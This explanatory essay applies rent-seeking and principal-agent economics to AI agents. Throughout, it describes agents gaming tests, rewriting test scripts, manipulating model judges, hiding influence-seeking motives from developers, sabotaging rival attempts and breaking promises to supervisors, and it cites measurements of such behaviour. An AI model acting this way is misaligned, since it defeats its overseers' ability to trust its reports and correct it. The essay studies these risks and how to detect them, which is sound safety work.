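# Whether capable AI agents would gain resources by capturing their overseers instead of producing value

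## Rent-seeking, capture and how AI agents are rewarded

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands, writing code and checking the results. Suppose an agent receives a faulty program and a script that tests it, and its score is the number of tests that pass. The agent can repair the program, or it can edit the script so that every test passes whatever the program does. The score is the same either way, but only the repair gives the user a working program.

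Economists distinguish between earning an income by making something that others want and getting one by winning over whoever hands incomes out. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) deliberately gave AI agents this choice with 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder that held the problem statement, an unfinished solution, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, and it could open and change all four. The agents rarely edited the tests.

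An AI agent's *overseer* is any person, model or program that judges the agent or decides what it receives. An *evaluator* is an overseer that scores the agent's work, as a test script does. An *allocator* is an overseer that divides compute (processor time), tasks, money or deployment among agents. The same overseer may do both jobs.

### Rent, transfer and waste

In economics, rent is whatever a producer receives above the minimum for which it would have been willing to produce (Econlib, *Gordon Tullock*). The literature on rent-seeking uses a narrower definition. *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) defines a rent as a privileged benefit that a competitive market would not have provided. Applied to AI agents, a *rent* is a gain that the value of the recipient's work does not justify, and *rent-seeking* is spending effort to obtain a rent instead of to create value. *The economic theory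 of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) distinguishes this from profit-seeking, because an entrepreneur who profits from a new product has created value.

Gordon Tullock introduced the idea of rent-seeking in a 1967 article, though the name came later. The article, now available as Tullock (2008), *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, begins by observing that economists deplored monopolies and tariffs, yet their own studies kept finding very small costs. According to Econlib, Arnold Harberger estimated that monopoly cost the United States about 0.1 percent of gross national product in the 1950s.

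Studies like Harberger's produced small estimates because they left out the extra money that customers pay to monopolists. When a monopolist raises its price, the customers who keep buying pay more and the monopolist collects the difference. This is a *transfer*, which moves wealth without changing the total. Other customers stop buying, and nobody gains the benefit they lose. This loss is *waste*, which economists call deadweight loss, and the studies counted only this part. Deadweight loss is roughly half the price rise times the lost sales, while the transfer is the whole price rise times the remaining sales. If the price rises 6 percent and sales fall by about as much, the deadweight loss is about 3 percent of the transfer.

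Tullock objected that people spend resources to get transfers. Theft is the clearest example. A theft only moves money, but, as Hillman and Long explain the argument, many would-be thieves put time and resources into their plans before anyone knows which of them will succeed. Society is poorer by that amount before any theft takes place. Monopoly profits attract the same kind of spending, both from firms that want the monopoly and from the firm that has to defend it.

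*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974), the working paper for a 1975 article, uses the example of a burglar who takes three radios from a house and drops one on the way out. The broken radio is a deadweight loss, while the other two are a transfer. Spending by burglars on burglary and by householders on protection is a further cost, and Posner set out to measure the equivalent cost for monopoly. His model assumes that anyone can compete for a monopoly, at constant cost. Firms then keep spending until the last dollar raises the expected value of the prize by one dollar, and their total spending equals the entire monopoly profit. In Tollison's example, ten rivals each spend $10,000 for a one-in-ten chance at $100,000.

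A *contest* is a competition in which all rivals, including the losers, spend effort to win a prize. *Dissipation* is the share of the prize's value that the rivals together spend trying to win it. They spend all of it in Tollison's example, but often less in later models. A contest's *decisiveness*, written r, is how strongly a lead in spending raises the chance of winning. When r is low, the biggest spender often loses, so heavy spending is less attractive.

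On Posner's assumptions, Harberger's estimate of the loss from monopoly rises from 0.1 percent to about 3.4 percent of national product. Posner did not trust this figure because Harberger had identified monopolies by their unusually high profits. If firms spend their monopoly profits on getting the monopoly, those profits will look ordinary. Anyone who tries to detect rent-seeking from the winner's net gain will have the same problem.

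Anne Krueger, who did not know Tullock's article, named the practice in 1974 in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, which examines how governments hand out import licenses and what firms do to get them. Where officials gave licenses in proportion to factory capacity, as in India, firms had a reason to build plant they did not need. Where officials divided licenses among all applicants, too many small importers entered the trade. Where officials decided case by case, firms traveled to the capital, moved there, or hired officials' relatives. Only case-by-case decisions give firms someone to persuade, but a fixed rule can also lead to wasted effort if firms can profitably inflate the quantity it is based on. An allocator that gave compute to whichever agent had the longest queue of work would have the same problem.

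Krueger estimated that rents equaled 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licenses alone equaled about 15 percent of Turkey's national product in 1968. Tollison reports both figures as sums wasted, but they measure the rents themselves, and the waste is as large only if people use up resources worth the full value of the rents in competing for them. Krueger also observed that most people who seek rents do not see themselves as doing so, and that firms seldom specialize in it but produce things and put part of their resources into gaining influence.

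Tollison counts a bribe as a transfer because the money only changes hands. But Krueger had already pointed out that if government posts come with bribes, people will compete for those posts by spending years on credentials or waiting unemployed.

Economists disagree about how far rent-seeking theory applies beyond government. Tollison doubts that it applies widely, arguing that private rivalry usually produces something useful, as when children who dream of professional basketball get healthy and enjoy themselves. Hillman and Long think it applies more widely. Their example is the university, where no objective criteria settle which papers are good, so authors work to satisfy editors and reviewers. They add that where markets are absent, the only way to benefit is to please another person. An AI agent in training is much closer to the academic author than to a firm in a competitive market,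 because its reward depends on an evaluator's verdict rather than on customers paying for a working program.

### Capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, although the phrase does not occur in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An industry can use the state's power to coerce to obtain cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, curbs on substitute products and fixed prices. Cash is often the least attractive of these, because newcomers arrive to share it, so industries prefer rules that keep newcomers out. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana set a load limit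 of 7,000 pounds for trucks that competed with the railroads and 14,000 pounds for trucks that did not. Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses little and has little reason to study the matter, while the industry has a great deal at stake.

For AI agents, *capture* is a state in which the overseer's decisions serve the agent it oversees instead of those it works for. Favorable decisions alone do not prove capture, as Stigler's own evidence illustrates. States with long rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, which Stigler attributed to railroads having less to fear from trucks on long routes. Carrigan and Coglianese relay another explanation, that those states may have been thinly populated, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people. They also find Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" too strong, because businesses often fight regulation and lose, and because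 the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within a few years of his article. Similarly, an evaluator that keeps favoring one agent may not be captured, since the agent may simply be better.

Lobbying of governments by AI companies is a separate subject, because there the rent-seeker is a firm and not the agent under oversight.

### How an AI agent gets its reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and a training program adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models this way in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. At each of the 600 steps in a run, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and the training program adjusted the parameters slightly based on the scores. Training strengthens whatever raised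 the score, whether good work or a trick, and the model need not want the score or know that it exists. The *reward channel* is the path by which a score is produced and reaches the agent or its training.

For open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, no simple program can check the answer, so developers train a second model to do the scoring. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A *reward model* learns to predict those preferences, and its scores then serve to train the first model. A standard method, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

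P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where s_A and s_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent. Truth and usefulness enter the score only so far as the people who compared the answers noticed them and cared. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where two larger reward models stood in for people, the small reward models used in training picked the preferred answer in about 80 percent of fresh pairs. Wang and colleagues describe the whole arrangement in the economists' terms: the model in training is a firm, the reward model is its regulator, and rent is the reward that real quality does not back.

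Code can be checked more directly. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) starts from real repairs in public software projects and restores the faulty version. It accepts a test script only if the script fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one. An agent's attempt then passes or fails that test. Such tests are easy to run and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. They can't check whether a web page looks right, for instance, so the Qwen Team uses a model to grade that against a list of criteria. A model judge captures more of the user's intention, but a stronger agent can learn to exploit it. Human experts are harder to exploit, but there are too few of them to grade all the attempts that training produces.

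An agent can still gain or lose from an overseer's decisions after training. Developers also run agents in teams, where an orchestrating agent divides a job among worker agents and decides how much compute each may use. These decisions matter even if nobody adjusts the workers' parameters, because a worker with more compute and more tasks can do more. If the orchestrating agent relies on the workers' own progress reports, it is in much the same position as the official who decides on import licenses case by case.

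### Work, hacking, manipulation and tampering

*Influence effort* is effort spent changing the overseer's decision without improving the work. The coding agent with the faulty program has four options, and two of them count as influence effort.

| Course | Example | Influence effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | The agent repairs the program | No |
| Reward hacking within fixed rules | It stores the expected answers to the visible tests in a lookup table | No, although the gain is a rent |
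| Evaluator manipulation | It assures a model judge that the program handles cases that it does not handle | Yes |
| Reward tampering | It rewrites the test script or the recorded score | Yes |

*Reward hacking* is getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks, records agents that did this by memorizing the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the real program. Such an agent doesn't change its overseer. The script applies the same rule as before, but that rule gives the work too high a score. *Evaluator manipulation* is misleading or persuading an evaluator into scoring the work above its worth. *Reward tampering* is changing the reward channel itself.

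The literature uses these terms more loosely, which matters when comparing figures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "reward hacking" as an umbrella term that includes interfering with the environment where the tests run, and Gabor and colleagues count most edits to the tests as hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed scoring rules from environments with loopholes, and says the border between them is fuzzy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates exploiting a score from tampering with it because the remedies differ. A better reward model can in principle stop an agent from exploiting a faulty score, but not from bypassing or rewriting the reward model. Preventing that may require more secure software and hardware.

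Some behavior is close to the line between evaluator manipulation and tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls it "feedback tampering" when an agent influences how its reward function is learned or updated. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies agents that manipulate users into giving good ratings. It rejects that term and calls the behavior "feedback gaming", because the agents exploit a weakness in how users rate and do not change what users value. This is still evaluator manipulation, because the user is the evaluator and gives a higher rating than the help deserved. A lasting change in the user's preferences would be closer to tampering.

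Reward models are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues found that one of theirs gave higher scores to confident detail, and that models trained on its scores learned to invent facts about things that do not exist. This is better described as hacking within fixed rules than as deceiving the evaluator. The reward model never checked facts, so the inventions did not get past any check, and Wang and colleagues found no text addressed to the grader when they compared answers it scored too highly with others of equal quality. The same inventions would be manipulation if the judge tried to establish the facts.

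## Judging whether an AI agent has a rent to seek and would seek it

Whether an agent could profit from influencing its overseer depends partly on the agent's situation. The overseer can assess that situation by answering five questions, without needing a theory of what the agent wants.

1. What is the prize? It may be a score, compute, tasks, money or continued deployment. The rent is whatever the agent could get beyond what its work justifies.
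2. Who decides? Several overseers may each control a different prize.
3. By what rule do they decide? A fixed rule leaves nobody to persuade, though the agent may still exploit it.
4. Through which channels could the agent change the decision? These include everything the overseer reads and any part of the reward channel that the agent can edit.
5. What work would the agent give up? If it can finish the job and influence the overseer as well, influence costs it little.

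An overseer can often estimate the rent. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. If one of ten tests is faulty and rejects correct programs, an agent that solves the problem properly passes nine. It can pass the tenth by adding a special case for it, and gain more by writing whatever the reward model overrates. These extra points are the rent. If no tests were faulty and the reward model made no mistakes, there would be no rent.

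Who decides matters even when the answer looks obvious, because winning one prize can make an agent lose another. For example, a trick that raises the score in training may lead the developer to retrain the model or keep it out of deployment. The table applies the five questions to three common arrangements.

| Question | Model trained against a reward model | Coding agent with access to its own tests | Sub-agents that report to an allocator of compute |
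|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | A higher score, which strengthens whatever earned it | A pass on every test | More compute and more tasks |
| Who decides | The reward model | The test script | The orchestrating agent |
| Rule | A learned formula, fixed until the developer retrains it | A count of passing tests | Usually judgment, case by case |
| Channels | The text of the answer | The program, the test files and the script | Progress reports, requests and shared files |
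| Work given up | Checking facts, or space for substance | The repair | Time and text that go into the report |

An agent trained against a reward model can exploit the reward model's scoring formula but cannot change it, unless the developer later retrains the reward model on ratings from people who have talked to the agent. In that case, what the agent tells those people affects the next formula.

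The developer can block the coding agent's most obvious way to cheat, editing the tests, by making them read-only. There is still a rent to seek, because faulty or incomplete tests reward programs that do not work. How much the agent gives up by cheating depends on how hard the repair would have been, and therefore on the agent's capability.

Like Krueger's importers, the sub-agents have someone to persuade. But a sub-agent gains from more compute only if it improves something the sub-agent's behavior tracks, such as its score on the present job. The scope of the job also matters. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests giving many sub-agents narrow tasks, such as making one part of training more efficient using a small share of the budget. Each then has less to gain from subverting its overseers than a single agent tasked with advancing AI in general. The drawback is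 that the sub-agents work together less well, much like departments in a bureaucracy.

### Where AI agents differ from firms

Contest theory predicts how much rivals spend by weighing the prize against what they give up to compete. A firm that lobbies gives up money it would rather keep, but a language model that writes three extra paragraphs to impress an evaluator may lose nothing it cares about. If rivals lose nothing they value by competing, the theory puts no limit on their effort beyond what they are allowed to spend. An overseer therefore has to find out what limits the agent in practice, which could be a cap on time or text, a penalty for long answers, the risk of losing the prize if someone notices, or the work that the agent leaves undone. Even where none of these applies, the operator still pays for the computing.

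Because training strengthens whatever raised the score, it can also produce rent-seeking that no agent chose. Suppose a model happens to end some reports with a confident claim that it has checked everything, and the evaluator scores those reports higher. After enough training, the model will make the claim routinely, whether or not it checks anything. Training also reinforces deliberate attempts. Ajeya Cotra points out in Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* that if an AI seizes reward even once, as an experiment, training strengthens whatever inclination led it to try.

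Economists can still treat such a model *as if* it wanted the score, because they only need to predict what it does when the payoffs change. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word "motivation" in the same way. They call an AI reward-seeking if its actions fit the goal of getting reward, without claiming that anything inside it resembles a desire or a belief. Their example of a motivation is that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one.

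But the as-if reading holds only if the behavior still fits the goal when the payoffs change. A model that has merely picked up a habit of skipping difficult tests will keep skipping them after the developer announces a penalty, until further training removes the habit. A model that responds to its expectations about reward may stop at once, so an audit can deter it during deployment.

### Whether training produces agents that seek influence

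Even if a rent exists, a trained agent might not seek it. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argued that training may well produce systems that seek influence, even though nobody wants them. Training tries out a vast number of policies, meaning ways of choosing actions, and keeps the ones that score well. Some of these policies may aim to gain influence, and one that understands its situation will score well in order to be kept and used. The developer would see the same scores from a policy that pursued the intended goal.

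Christiano did not claim to know how often influence-seeking would appear. He worried because a great many goals give an AI some reason to gain influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He was partly reassured that training changes policies gradually, so an AI might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too unsophisticated for influence-seeking to raise its score. But the AI eventually becomes sophisticated enough, and if it still understands the intended goal imperfectly, a little more influence-seeking may improve its score as much as a slightly better understanding would. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear nearly every time despite a serious effort to prevent it.

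Oversight may not help much. If overseers give more influence to systems that seem well-behaved, seeming well-behaved becomes the best way to get influence. Overseers who cannot keep up with the systems they watch will need automated help, and training could make the automated overseers seek influence too.

In Christiano's story, though, the influence-seekers begin by making themselves useful, providing services people pay for and giving reasonable advice. In the economists' terms, they are earning profits, so there is no rent to detect. They change course only once another strategy would gain them more, so an agent's good record under close supervision is weak evidence about what it would do with more power.

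The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He drew on the large literature about principals, who delegate work, and agents, who do it for them. An agent earns an *agency rent* when neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything it knows and does. Hanson expects these rents to grow roughly in proportion to the amount of work delegated. If people delegate twice as much and get twice as much value from it, they also lose about twice as much to imperfect agents, but they are still better off. He understood Christiano to predict that rents would grow so much faster that people would end up worse off, and he knew of nothing in the literature to support that.

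Hanson also denied that economists had found that smarter agents are more troublesome, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and it is far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing more capable ones. By his account, economists have found that delegation is harder when, among other things, actions are better hidden, outcomes are noisier, and agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate.

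AI agents may differ from human agents on the factors Hanson lists. An agent that works faster than anyone can read hides much of what it does, intentionally or not, and copies of one model may coordinate more easily than strangers do. But an operator can replace one copy with another at almost no cost, which is rarely true of a human expert. Hanson's factors are a useful checklist for a particular deployment, but for AI agents as a whole, some suggest larger rents and others suggest smaller ones.

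Principal-agent theory gives limited support to either side. It shows that an agent can earn a rent when its interests differ from the principal's and monitoring is imperfect, although enough competition between agents can bid the rent away. It gives no general figure for the size of the rent, because results depend heavily on the details of the task and the contract. Few of its models include an agent more capable than the principal. Most assume that someone can enforce the contract and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. In such a model, even a perfectly rational agent cannot surprise its principal, whereas a coding agent may pass a test in a way its developer never thought of.

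The theory also doesn't contradict Christiano, who does not think his scenario requires unusually large rents. Suppose that AI agents keep 5 percent of the value of whatever they handle. Rents then grow in proportion to delegation, as Hanson expects, and people get richer as they delegate more, but the agents' holdings grow too. The theory measures only what the principal loses on the delegated task, so it doesn't cover what the agents eventually do with those holdings. Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that rents will grow explosively, but a weaker reason to ignore them.

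### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, has tried to work out what a misaligned AI produced by training would want. Its *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, uses that name for AIs that aim to do well in whatever process selects them, or aim for something closely tied to doing well, such as reward. The main alternatives are *schemers*, which want to be selected because it serves some long-term goal, and *kludges*, which have a patchwork of narrow motives, such as passing tests in some situations and flattering the user in others. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that the best-adapted versions of all three behave alike in training, so a developer can't tell from training scores which one has emerged.

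The argument for expecting fitness-seekers is based on simplicity. A single goal that works in every training environment is reinforced in all of them, while a narrow habit is reinforced only in some. A schemer also has a single goal, but it needs the extra step of reasoning that doing well in training serves that goal. If training never requires this step, it may fade away. Redwood Research is not certain of any of this, and it presents the following types as idealized cases that real AIs would combine.

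A *reward-seeker* wants a high reward in the current episode, which is the set of actions that share one reward. It would use a bug that let it overwrite the reward used in training, even if the tests failed and the log showed a low score. Reward-seekers should be fairly easy to notice at first, because the current episode is their only chance to get what they want and they have little reason to care what developers do to them afterwards.

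Some AIs might care about even less than an episode. In basic reinforcement learning, training strengthens each action according to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *return-seeker* cares only about the return on its present action. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode, so a return-seeker acts just as a reward-seeker would. The two act differently when training does not treat all actions in an episode alike, for instance because of technical limits on how far it may adjust each one. Redwood Research thinks return-seekers may be somewhat safer, because an agent that cares about only one action has little room to plot against its overseer. It puts limited weight on this, since return-seekers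 could still find ways to cooperate across actions.

An *influence-seeker* tries to be the AI that does the work in deployment, even if it must give up reward to get there. Its natural target for capture is the developer, who decides whether to deploy it. Redwood Research sees several ways in which such an AI could arise. A schemer could keep seeking selection after losing the part of its reasoning that explained why. More worryingly, developers could create influence-seekers by accident. If they notice reward-seeking and train against its visible signs, they may end up with an AI that takes care not to show any. An influence-seeker is hard to spot because it has a reason to hide its motives, since it would lose its chance of deployment if developers noticed them.

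Redwood Research's list also includes an AI that wants its reward to be high relative to other attempts at the same prompt. Some training methods grade each attempt against the rest of its group, which creates a contest in the economists' sense. If one attempt found a way to sabotage the others, training would reinforce the sabotage.

In its later post, Redwood Research argues that most fitness-seekers are less dangerous than schemers. Many would be easy to satisfy, since a developer can give a high score while giving up almost nothing. They are also selfish, so one reward-seeking copy would report another if reporting earned a reward, which makes it harder for a group of them to capture an overseer together. Both points apply least to influence-seekers, which seek something harder for the developer to grant and may cover for other copies to avoid being withdrawn along with them.

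On this account, the most immediate danger is what Redwood Research calls Potemkin work, which is good only in the respects that someone might check. This is probably the most common rent that an overseer of AI agents faces, because the agent gets full credit for a job it did properly only where it shows. But poor work in unchecked places does not prove fitness-seeking, because an AI may also be bad at things on which it received little feedback in training.

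### Selection among copies of an agent

The argument so far has relied on the idea that selection can favor a behavior whatever the agent's goals are. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give this idea a mathematical form. In their model, a population of copies of one agent repeatedly faces a choice between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, and it is the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m new copies, and the others produce none. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, and the environment rewards the task with probability p, the population's long-run growth rate is

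log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The population grows fastest when the share of copies that choose the task (f) equals the probability that the environment rewards the task (p). If p is 80 percent, the best split is 80 percent of copies choosing the task and 20 percent observing the rule. A single copy would do better by always choosing the task, since it would then succeed 80 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent if it chose at random in those proportions. But if every copy always chose the task, they would all die out the first time the environment rewarded observing the rule instead.

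If the same agents are placed in a sandbox, a closed environment in which an automatic scorer checks only whether they finish the task, then p is 1 and the growth rate is log m + log f, which keeps rising as more copies choose the task. The population that always chooses the task outgrows every other. The objectives the designers gave the agents make no difference, because copying depends only on what the agents do. A developer who selects agents in such a sandbox should expect them to act as if only the score mattered.

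Good conduct that an agent learned earlier gives some protection. Brennan and colleagues also study an agent that chooses the task about as often as the environment has rewarded it in the past. If the agent has met a situation 100 times among people who always rewarded following the rule, it takes another 100 encounters in the sandbox before it breaks the rule at least half the time. However, its first violation is more likely than not to come within 12 encounters. With 1,000 earlier encounters, these figures rise to 1,000 and 37, so ten times as much good experience delays the first violation only about threefold. If the agent forgets, so that each new encounter moves it a tenth of the way toward the latest lesson, seven encounters in the sandbox are enough to reverse any amount of earlier training.

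Small neural networks showed a similar contrast. A network that kept retraining on its whole history broke the rule 12 percent of the time after 21 sandbox encounters per situation. Comparable networks that trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97 percent of the time after three or four encounters. Brennan and colleagues do not claim that large language models work the same way, and they propose an experiment to test this.

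The model's more serious limit for the question of capture is that it treats the rewarded action as something agents cannot affect. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out agents that manipulate their evaluators. The model explains how selection can produce agents that break rules to score higher. If some copies could also change which action gets rewarded, selection would presumably favor them too, but the model does not show how strongly.

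### Telling a reward-driven agent from one that values the work

An agent that values the work and an agent that values the reward behave the same way as long as the evaluator rewards good work. An overseer can tell them apart only when good work goes unrewarded or something other than good work is rewarded.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what two copies of a model believed about their evaluator by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an evaluator that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool on a coding task, which it could complete only by breaking the promise.

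The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late version's honesty depended much more than an early version's on what it believed the evaluator rewarded. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the evaluator rewarded completion, and 9 percent when it believed the evaluator rewarded honesty. The early version's figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap also widened during training on a second task, in which the model faced pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

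The method has to make the evaluator's wishes conflict with another party's. In early trials the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models inferred that the other parties must want the same, so a model that followed the evaluator might have been trying to please the user. Telling a model in the prompt what the evaluator prefers doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognize a test. One model sided with the user on the grounds that evaluators would reward this.

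Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please, respectively, the evaluator, the user and the company's leaders. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the user-pleasing model appeared to lean slightly toward the evaluator, which they attributed to weak training. They also measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, o3's tendency to side with the evaluator grew during training, while its preferences among the other parties changed little. The growth was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. The original version of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the evaluator by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for a version whose training had taught it to cheat on tests.

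These results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its evaluator than to the people it works for. They cover a limited range of tasks, mostly coding, and they don't show why a model follows its evaluator, because a model that pleases the evaluator in order to be deployed and gain influence would get the same results as one that simply wants reward.

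Overseers who cannot retrain a model can make simpler observations. They can remove the reward, for example by making it clear to the agent that certain tests no longer count. A reward-seeking agent that believes this will turn its effort elsewhere, one acting from habit will continue as before, and one that values the work will keep trying to make the program run. Overseers can also keep some careful evaluations out of training and compare the agent's work on them with its work where it expects to be checked.

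A further test, which Brennan and colleagues propose, is to raise the value of the task while leaving the rule and the harm from breaking it unchanged. Suppose that an agent weighs task against rule with fixed weights, so that its probability of breaking the rule is

1 / (1 + e^−(a·T − b·C))

where T is what is at stake in the task, C is what is at stake in the rule, and a and b are the weights. If a is above zero, a large enough T will push this probability close to 1. In their numerical example, with C at 2.5, the agent breaks the rule more often than not once T passes 3.4, even though people never reward it for doing so. An agent that has learned to treat all such situations alike breaks the rule equally often at every T. A rising rate of violations is therefore a warning that the agent's good conduct has a price.

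In Redwood Research's "honest tests", the developer truthfully offers an AI full control over its own training in an isolated environment and watches whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should accept, even if it knows that the developer will then refuse to deploy it. Both an influence-seeker and an agent that values the work should decline, so declining does not rule out that an agent seeks influence. Declining is even weaker evidence if the developer has retrained earlier versions for accepting, because the AI may have learned not to believe the offer.

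## Working out when influence pays an agent better than work

An agent that responds to reward may still do better by working, even when a rent is available. It has limited time, text or compute, so using more of it to influence an evaluator leaves less for the job. Employees face the same choice when their employer can measure only part of what they do, and economists have worked out how employees are likely to divide their effort.

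### Effort moves to what the evaluator measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to drill the basic skills on the test. A footnote mentions a teacher in South Carolina who went further and gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

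In their model, an agent does two kinds of work, and the employer can measure only one of them. More effort on one kind makes effort on the other more costly to the agent, so paying for measured work reduces unmeasured work. If the measure is free of error, the best rate of pay for measured work is

rate = B₁ − d·B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and d is a half, the employer should pay 6 per unit instead of 10. If d is 1.25, the best rate is zero.

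In the extreme case, the agent has a single pool of attention that it can direct wherever it likes. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. Any bonus for speed would draw all the builder's attention to speed, so the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus. This result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive, and will divide it as the employer asks if no part of it pays better than another. A language model already trained to follow instructions may be in a similar position. If so, further training on a score that covers only part of the task could make it worse at everything the score leaves out.

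Holmstrom and Milgrom treat manipulation only briefly. If the agent can inflate the measure that determines its pay by wasting some resources, a stronger reward leads to both more work and more manipulation. The employer should therefore choose a rate of pay that balances the extra work against the waste.

An employer can also encourage a task by making the alternatives less rewarding. The model predicts that firms will restrict private business on company time most tightly when performance is hard to measure. An employer can safely give a salesperson on commission more freedom than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to do the firm's work. Similarly, an overseer that cannot judge the quality of an AI agent's work may get better results by reducing what the agent can gain from influence than by increasing the reward for work.

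### A model of an AI agent under partial evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI agents. They start from five axioms: (1) the quality of the agent's work has several dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity; (2) the evaluation covers only some of these dimensions; (3) the agent responds to the evaluation; (4) the agent has finite resources; and (5) when an agent uses several tools, the interactions between them add more dimensions of quality.

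In the model, the agent acts as if it gave each dimension a weight that mixes the evaluator's priorities with the principal's. Let v be the principal's weight on a dimension, s the evaluator's weight, and λ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the evaluation, as opposed to the principal's aims, drives the agent. The *distortion index* is the agent's weight divided by the principal's:

D = λ·(s/v) + (1 − λ) if the evaluator measures the dimension

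D = 1 − λ if it does not

Unmeasured dimensions always have the lowest index. Since the budget is fixed, the agent shifts effort from them to the other dimensions, and Wang and Huang prove that it gives them less than the principal would want. No training method avoids this as long as λ is above zero and the evaluation leaves something out. But the proof doesn't establish a minimum size for the loss. If λ is close to zero, the agent behaves almost as the principal wishes, so an overseer who knows that reward hacking is inevitable still knows little about how much of it to expect.

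The index is meant to predict where problems will arise before the agent is deployed. A developer can compute s by checking how a reward model's score responds to small changes in each dimension, ask experts or users for v, and estimate λ by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. For example, three dimensions might matter equally to the principal, with λ at one half. If the evaluator weights user satisfaction three times as heavily as the principal does, weights accuracy 1.2 times as heavily, and ignores brevity, the indices are 2, 1.1 and 0.5. If quality in each dimension grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 73 percent of its effort into satisfaction, 22 percent into accuracy and 5 percent into brevity, while the principal would want a third in each.

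This calculation also shows that Wang and Huang are mistaken to state that an agent overinvests in any measured dimension with an index above 1, because accuracy has an index of 1.1 here and loses effort. An agent with a fixed amount of effort can't overinvest in every dimension, so a dimension gains effort only if its index is high compared with the others. The index is still useful for ranking dimensions by risk. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work, and the main difficulty in practice may be dividing the quality of a real task into dimensions.

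#### More tools, more to check

The fifth axiom leads to a result about agents with many tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension, whether the agent uses it correctly, and each pair of tools that interact adds at least one more. If all pairs interact, T tools give at least T + T(T − 1)/2 dimensions, which is 55 for ten tools and 5,050 for a hundred. An evaluator that can run five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55 dimensions in the first case, but 500 of the 5,050 in the second. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions covered falls toward zero. Wang and Huang think few developers could keep up such spending for long.

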